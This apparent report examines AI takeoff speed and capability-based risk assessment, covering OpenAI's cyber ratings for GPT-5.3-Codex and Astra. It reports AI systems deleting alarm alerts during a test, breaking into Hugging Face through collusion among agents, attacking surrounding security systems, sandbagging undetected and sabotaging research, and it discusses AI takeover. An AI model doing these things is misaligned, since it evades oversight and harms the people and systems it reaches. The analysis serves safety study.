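GovAI also calculates how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by about 2.6, but it also makes the next doubling about twice as hard. Growth therefore becomes 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

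The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings. GovAI sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, the estimated time software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, to be cautious, gives a total of about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months begin when AI does *all* of the research, which has not happened yet, and end when progress is ten times as fast. That endpoint is a speed and does not correspond to any particular level of AI, so the result can't be compared directly with Davidson's three years or with Bostrom's time from human level to superintelligence.

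The calculation also assumes that r stays constant, that nothing else slows progress and that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. The last assumption is natural when better software makes AI cheaper to run, but less so when it makes AI smarter, because nobody knows how many average researchers are worth one brilliant researcher. GovAI notes that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace a genius, in which case gains in intelligence would matter more than the calculation assumes.

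The estimate of λ is somewhat suspect. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but in the standard theory, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing quickly over the same period. GovAI warns that researchers may therefore have credited software with gains that came from bigger computers, which would make the estimate of r too high.

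The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them, so the speed could be different even if r is correct. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be about 1.39, as it is with GovAI's averages. Each doubling would then take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

However, the 17-month calculation starts from today's pace of research, and research might speed up immediately if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model in one test of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies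 now employ thousands.

### Four sources of friction

Diminishing returns are the only one of the four frictions GovAI discusses that is built into r. In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI shows signs of the same pattern. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This is a reason to expect a sizeable β, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Costs would be expected to rise while people do the research, since better software doesn't create more people. It is still unclear whether AI labour would grow fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

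A shortage of compute or data could stop the loop even if r is high. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on the same kind of chips that train the final system, and millions of AI researchers would have to share those chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

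Whether software alone could produce an explosion depends heavily on how large the experiments must be. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, GovAI concludes from the limited data that it could not. More efficient software wouldn't remove this constraint, because it would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. The constraint is much less serious if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full scale, and they can already extrapolate some results from very small systems.

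Data limits progress less evenly across fields. GovAI cites a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. AI research has some of the same advantages, because a program can test whether a change makes training more efficient. Testing an idea in biology often requires a slow and expensive experiment, so AI may improve much faster at AI research than at medicine.

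Some **tasks may be hard to automate**, and these can hold back overall progress. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no computing power, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. GovAI cites theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but there is no good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

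**Slow processes** are the last friction. A large training run can take three months or more, and even a brilliant AI researcher can't learn the result before the run finishes. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient. GovAI found no direct evidence on how far these workarounds can go. That limit matters a great deal to the mathematics, because the formula behind the 17-month result lets each doubling take less time than the last without limit.

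### How short can a round get?

Suppose software quality can keep doubling without limit, the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second then takes 4.8 months and the third 3.84. Ten doublings take about 27 months in total, and infinitely many would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

On a graph, the curve would become vertical at month 30, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. GovAI's series also has one at about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up, when software quality would become infinite. GovAI acknowledges that this is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point.

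Ord's answer concerns the generation time, his term for how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Earlier models treated the loop as continuous, but Ord models it as a series of separate rounds. He proves that there is a vertical asymptote only if the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity and the times taken by infinitely many rounds add up to a finite number. The second condition requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough.

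If no round can take less than a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the gains. In the made-up series, suppose each doubling takes one round. The ninth doubling takes 1.007 months, so the limit doesn't affect it. The tenth would have taken 0.81 months but now takes a full month, as does every doubling after it.

| Doubling | Length with no minimum (months) | Finished by month, no minimum | Finished by month, one-month minimum |
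|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 2.46 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 9th | 1.01 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 10th | 0.81 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| 13th | 0.41 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| 20th | 0.09 | 29.7 | 37.0 |

The two versions are almost identical for more than two years. At month 30, the first is infinite, while the second has doubled 13 times, making the software about 8,000 times as good as at the start. From the ninth doubling onwards, the second version grows exponentially, doubling every month. This is six times as fast as at the beginning, so people living through it probably wouldn't call it slow.

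The one-month minimum is invented, but Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. He points out that loops vary in length. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, while improving a model's main training takes months and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortens the loops, settle into a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off as the software approaches some limit.

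A small change to the series shows how hard it would be to identify an approaching asymptote from data. Suppose the first round takes six months, the second takes half that time, the third a third of it, and so on. The first ten rounds take only 17.6 months, against 26.8 in the original series, so this series would look much more explosive to an observer. But its times add up to infinity, so it has no vertical asymptote. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later.

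### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. Applying this definition tests how strong the loop is at a particular time, which current data can at least address. The definition includes no start or end date, so it doesn't give a length for takeoff.

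They multiply three quantities: the return to research (essentially r, with computing power counted as part of the research effort), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1.

The loop can still be too weak when r is above 1, because people still do part of the work. Under full automation, GovAI assumes that a 1% improvement in software raises effective research labour by 1%, so r alone determines the result. Today the increase is smaller. With an r of 1.4, it would have to be at least 0.7% for the loop to be strong enough.

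Cunningham and colleagues quantify the test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate, based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, is that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came into use. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

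The estimate is tentative. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, compared with 0.6 based on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Naam refers to their model, so the gap shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and says he could turn out to have underestimated it, as many forecasters have.

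Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Evidence from one company, Anthropic, complicates this. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

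That is the most direct evidence so far that the loop has a large effect, but outsiders can't fully check it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR thinks the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

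The finding also doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. A company can double its pace once because its staff have better tools, then stay at that pace. To pass the test, progress would have to keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding people and chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later systems. The paper shows that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, much as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if money and chips are driving it.

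### What is measured and what is assumed

Some of the inputs to these models are measurable now. Cunningham and colleagues list what researchers know about them and what companies would need to publish, and the other sources add a little.

| Quantity | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Estimates from about threefold, for the main stage of training, to tenfold for the whole process | Reliable figures for the computing power behind models since 2024 |
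| Growth in research staff | Total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year | Separate counts of researchers and engineers |
| Computing power for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Its share of all research spending |
| Computing power for running AI researchers | No public data | Any figures from companies |
| Time to complete a round | Large training runs can take three months or more | Regular reports of generation times, which Ord recommends |

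Better reporting would narrow the range for r and show whether the loop is getting stronger. Forecasters would still not know what r will be when AI does all the research, because the existing estimates come from a period when people did nearly all of it. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, and it is unclear how to convert a million copies of an AI into that unit. GovAI adds that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

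Some evidence therefore supports the claim that progress would accelerate after full automation, but the 17-month figure is a conditional calculation. Quoting it without its starting point could mislead readers, since the wait for full automation could be longer than the takeoff that follows. Davidson's three-year figure similarly depends on a gap in effective compute that nobody has measured.

The current pace of progress is easier to measure than any of this, and it matters even if there is no explosion. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even though the loop would not be explosive in any mathematical sense.

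## How is risk described by capability?

Describing risk by capability means starting from a particular harm, such as a long power cut or an engineered epidemic, and working out which abilities an AI system would need to cause it or help someone cause it. A developer can then test a system for those abilities before anyone else uses it. Arguments for this approach draw on criticism of the word "intelligence" and on a different picture of what advanced AI might look like.

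### Capabilities instead of intelligence

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna suggested that people discussing catastrophic risk say "capabilities" where they would normally say "intelligence". Some people tie intelligence to consciousness, and others dismiss the danger because the word has no agreed definition. These disputes matter little to the risk of losing control of an AI system, since a system that plans and manipulates well enough could overpower people without understanding anything in a deeper sense. Krakovna's advice was only about how to discuss the risk, and she did not object to studying intelligence.

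A drawback of the new word is that a list of capabilities makes each one sound optional, so a listener may ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception. Krakovna expected such abilities to arrive together, because planning, research, manipulation and deception probably all improve as systems get larger. For example, a chess program might learn to feint just by learning to win. Similarly, OpenAI has since built GPT-5.3-Codex to write software, and the model also proved good at breaking into software.

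Krakovna's argument is about "intelligence", and it only partly works when extended to "takeoff". Bostrom's takeoff ends at superintelligence, so it shares any vagueness in that word. But Davidson already defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, and people can still disagree about how long takeoff would last.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler objected to the picture of a single AI agent that improves itself until it takes off. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed analysing advanced AI as a large set of services, each performing some task.

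Drexler's argument starts from how people build AI. Research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate, so AI will gradually automate the work of improving AI. Each improvement then speeds up the next, without any system having to rewrite itself. Eventually there would be AI services for nearly everything, including building new services. Drexler (2019) treats this ability to develop new services as a form of general intelligence in his January slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*.

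Translation illustrates why he thought such systems might be safer. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when the text is translated, so it doesn't need plans that extend beyond that.

Drexler thought automated research was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, and that agents able to transform themselves would be harder to build and add little value. He also expected AI services to bring many risks, since bad actors could use these services and developers could build dangerous agents with them.

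One part of this picture has held up poorly, because companies now put many services into one general model. OpenAI tests a single system, GPT-6 Astra, for its abilities in cyberattack, biology and AI research. Drexler's advice about what to study has held up better, since the testers look at what the model can do and don't have to decide first whether it is a mind.

### From a harm to a decision

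Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out much of the current method in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They recommended testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for a tendency to use them harmfully. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling such capabilities, in December 2023.

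In full, the method has six steps:

1. Write a threat model. For example, a criminal group breaks into a power company's network, reaches the machines that control the grid and shuts them down.
2. Identify a capability that the group lacks and an AI could supply, such as finding a way past the network's defences.
3. Set a threshold, which is how good an AI must be at this before the developer acts.
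4. Test each new model against the threshold.
5. If a model reaches it, add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it.
6. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Setting the threshold before the test matters because a company that has just built a valuable model has an obvious motive to decide that the model's abilities fall slightly short of dangerous. A written threshold makes this harder.

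Describing risk by capability is mostly ordinary risk management. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a standard process in which an organisation sets its risk criteria, identifies and analyses the risks, judges them against the criteria and reduces them until they are acceptable. They find that AI developers' safety practices often depart from this process and may even undermine it.

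### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. The table defines them in two areas and gives the ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. OpenAI also has levels for the automation of AI research, where Astra is below High.

| Area | High | Critical | Astra's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical |
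| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | High |

A hardened system has extra defences against attack. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and it is especially dangerous because no repair exists.

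### GPT-5.3-Codex reaches High

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. To choose its tests, the company had looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), each of these attacks required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI matched each skill with a test.

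Professional-level hacking puzzles tested how well GPT-5.3-Codex finds flaws, and it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks real web applications, tested consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%.

The gap was wider on Cyber Range, where a model has to plan and complete an attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. In one scenario, it discovered on its own that a server was running altered software, found a copy and reverse-engineered it to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers told them which memory addresses to use.

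The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, but OpenAI called this "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

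Irregular, a security firm that also tested the model, describes the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation*. The firm's results support that description. The model did well on separate tasks but completed none of the exercises in the firm's CyScenarioBench, which require planning over many stages.

The rating still had practical effects. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors check for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to an older model that is worse at hacking. Any logged-in user could use the model's full abilities by default, but people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep full access.

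### Astra reaches Critical

Six months later the same question came up about the next level, Critical. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached Critical. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Some of the most impressive scores were weak evidence. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers, into working attacks. But Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was working on and instead used a different one it remembered.

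OpenAI therefore collected 20 flaws that had become public too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and could intervene for safety but not offer ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

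Whether this amounts to Critical depends on how one reads the loose terms "many" and "hardened" in the definition. The experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested more targets, and Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra also completed nine of the ten CyScenarioBench exercises at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in February. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI counts its own two targets as hardened, so the two organisations seem to use the word differently.

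OpenAI's own wording has varied too. In a post before the February release, it described High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds a lot like its current definition of Critical. Calling Astra Critical seems reasonable, but another company could have rated it High based on the same results.

The higher rating had a greater effect because it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, restricted the model's network access, monitored its reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI also stopped certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August.

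The threshold was not the only reason OpenAI gave for stronger precautions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and Astra's possible rating, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done because of the rating alone.

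At release, OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Other users got a version with extra monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI's leadership decided, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The company published a summary but kept the full report private. Outsiders can read the definition of Critical, which Astra met, but they can't see how much remaining risk OpenAI was willing to accept.

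### Biology needs stand-ins

Experts can let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory. Nobody can responsibly ask a model to make a new virus to see whether the virus spreads, so biological tests have to measure performance on other tasks that seem to require similar skills.

For the High level, OpenAI uses questions about laboratory work, such as why a procedure failed. Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High, again as a precaution.

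For the Critical level, the company uses prediction tasks based mostly on unpublished experiments. In one, a model predicts how readily three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through proteins from 35 mammals. (The researchers used versions of the viruses that cannot reproduce.) Astra's best score was 0.45, below the mark of 0.75, and it also missed the marks on the other three tests.

OpenAI admits that these marks are hard to set. For the coronavirus task, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.75 could help design a dangerous virus, or that one scoring 0.45 could not. The cyber rating deserves more confidence than the biological one because it is based on attacks that worked.

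Anthropic sets a similar threshold. Its first level for chemical and biological weapons concerns help with known weapons, and its second concerns help with new ones. In a September 2026 system card, the company reported that its model had reached the first level but not the second. OpenAI rates Astra at the top level in cybersecurity but below it in biology, which is another example of uneven capability.

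### The same capability can carry different risks

Ziosi and colleagues use a definition from international safety standards, in which risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. A capability threshold does not specify how likely or how severe the harm would be.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model could help someone carry out an attack that causes $10 billion in damage, and each person with access has a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out such an attack in a given year. The expected loss is $10 million a year if 100 people have access and $100 billion a year if a million do. The risk differs by a factor of 10,000, although the model and its capability rating are the same in both cases.

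Capability levels can also fail to reflect how severe the harm would be. OpenAI's cyber levels cover large, sustained campaigns but not ordinary crime such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, so criminals could still do a lot of damage by using a model below the threshold to commit many small crimes. If defenders use a model above the threshold to find and repair flaws before attackers do, it could make people safer.

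After a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI considers specific ways it could be misused. Its scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI examines whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or money an attacker would need, considering small groups as well as well-funded ones. Limiting access to the model then makes misuse less likely. But OpenAI gives no probabilities, and any estimates would be very uncertain because there is little history of such attacks.

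Measuring capability first is a sensible response to this uncertainty. If a model can't perform an essential step in an attack, it is unlikely to enable that attack, whatever its users intend. A low rating is therefore fairly strong evidence that the harm is unlikely, while a high rating is a much weaker guide to how likely it is. As models improve, fewer of them can be considered safe on the basis of low ratings. According to OpenAI, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was so good at sabotaging AI research in simple simulations that arguments for safety based on inability had become less convincing.

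### Tests can err in both directions

OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound" on what Astra can do, because better prompts, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. Refusals can also lower a score. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's raw score was equivalent to 38 correct answers, below the mark of 48, but the model had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to be on the safe side, which raises the score to 54. A model could also fail deliberately, and when testers told Astra to do this and hide it, they often could not detect it.

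Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Memory may have helped Astra on ExploitBench. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out working proteins without being told how many each set contained. Some unfinished versions inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one.

Developers can reduce both kinds of error by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, bringing in outside testers and replacing tests that have become too easy. Some error will remain, so they also have to decide which kind they would rather make.

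OpenAI chose to risk a false alarm with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and this may most affect the defenders who most need a good hacking model. Risking a false alarm still seems better than releasing a dangerous model by mistake, provided OpenAI keeps testing and is willing to relax the safeguards if the evidence allows.

### Ability and inclination

OpenAI considers both the danger that people could misuse Astra and the danger that it could take harmful actions nobody authorised. A model's capability level is a poor guide to how likely it is to act without authorisation. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and it had not rated any other model Critical, the top level, so the agents responsible were all below that level.

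After the incident, OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test that the agents had been attempting. In it, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more dangerous than Astra in this simulation, despite having a lower rating. Without its usual safeguards, it attacked those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

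That comparison might not hold elsewhere. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Good behaviour in any number of test runs cannot prove that a model will always behave well, although a single successful break-in is enough to prove an ability.

Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing for harmful tendencies from the start, but the thresholds don't cover them. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass tests of their behaviour before its staff can use them, though its High and Critical thresholds still refer only to what a model can do.

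Even when the worry is about a model's inclination to misbehave, its capabilities matter because they limit what it could achieve. In another OpenAI test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in the company's internal systems, while Sol broke through one. Astra would therefore be harder to stop than Sol if it tried to escape its restrictions.

### Dangers missing from the list

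Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities change with its instructions, its tools and the software around it. They also find that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to avoid setting off a network's alarms, but it set off so many that the test stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this route, and the testers had overlooked it even though they built the network themselves. It is much harder to foresee what a model could do in the outside world.

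Developers can catch more dangers by lengthening their lists, but only dangers that experts can imagine. To prepare for a model that might be Critical in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped it decide which obstacles to test.

If Krakovna is right that capabilities tend to improve together, a model that makes large gains on every test has probably also gained abilities that no test covers. Its developer could treat those gains as a warning of dangers nobody has listed and respond with broader safeguards. This resembles the reasoning behind takeoff concepts, in which a general rise in AI's abilities is a reason for concern before anyone can name the harm. The similarity suggests that a list of capabilities works better alongside some measure of overall progress.

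### Many agents at once

Testing a single agent may not reveal what a large group will do. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Drexler had argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The incident doesn't refute this, since stricter isolation might have prevented it, but it shows that developers can't assume the conditions needed to disrupt collusion are in place.

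People can create a similar problem by spreading an attack over several accounts, so that no single request looks harmful. OpenAI tries to account for this by assessing whole operations and campaigns. It also let Astra direct up to 64 subordinate agents in the experts' browser and operating-system tests, which is more realistic than testing one agent alone. But those agents worked for a single model on a task OpenAI had set, so the tests don't show what 1,200 agents might do if they found a way to talk to each other.

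## Does speed add to the danger once the capabilities are known?

A government with a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each would know what to defend against, but not how long it had between the first sign of a capability and the day someone could do serious harm with it. People use takeoff concepts partly to estimate that time, so the concepts are worth keeping only if speed affects the danger even when the capabilities stay the same. Some authors think speed affects it less than people assume.

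### Catastrophe without a fast takeoff

Carlsmith argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe even without a fast, discontinuous or concentrated takeoff. He bases his argument on systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help those plans succeed. They don't have to outperform people at everything that matters strategically, so a system could excel at strategy and still be poor at engineering.

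This argument applies however quickly the system arrived. Carlsmith expects people to find such systems hard to refuse, even if they suspect the systems might seek power for themselves. During a pandemic, for example, people would feel strong pressure to use one that could design a vaccine. If many of these systems sought power in ways nobody intended, people could lose control to them collectively, even if no single system dominated the others. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have little power over their own future even though no single human rules the world.

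A slower takeoff would probably give more warning, because weaker systems are more likely to misbehave clumsily and get caught. Carlsmith calls these incidents warning shots, and he doubts they would be enough. Developers might fix only the visible behaviour, since a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people will notice, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Some companies would continue anyway, and their competitors would feel pressure to follow. He finds climate change a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

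This is a good argument that slow progress would not be enough to keep people safe, but it doesn't show that speed makes no difference. Carlsmith himself says that the features of a dramatic takeoff "can make an important difference", and one of his worries is that highly capable systems might follow the first warning shots so closely that nobody has time to learn from them. In 2021 he put the probability of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Someone could accept either figure as an average across takeoff speeds and still think the risk is much higher if takeoff lasts weeks than if it lasts decades.

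### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to worry less about the speed of AI research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which AI methods improve is "not directly relevant" to AI's impact. They reject fast takeoff scenarios and predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

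Their case relies on the delay between inventing a method and using it widely. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that had already been made.

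Real-world learning can also be slow. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but took more than two decades because safety limited their practice on real roads.

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from an attacker, who can use a new tool without redesigning a factory. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same two authors, acknowledges this. Its argument about misuse relies instead on resilience (society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm) and on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability).

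Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these programs, but they became important tools for defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. The transition to an internet full of automated attacks was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again, and they don't think the AI transition will go smoothly by default.

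Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience because it is hard to build a model that nobody can misuse. In their example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a filter on the recipient's side can check for suspicious patterns whoever wrote the message. Such defences work against people as well as AI, so governments can strengthen them without knowing how fast AI will improve, though they take time to build.

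### The most aggressive users

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it, even though hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis tools.

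That figure counts doctors who used ChatGPT but doesn't measure how much they relied on it, so it is less impressive than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out this problem in similar statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Surveys of this kind don't establish how quickly AI is changing ordinary work.

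The reply is much stronger when applied to AI companies. They face little regulation, are skilled at using AI, and already use their latest models internally. If the feedback loop runs inside these companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories will hardly delay it. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test, also shows that AI systems can do damage before anyone deploys them in the usual sense.

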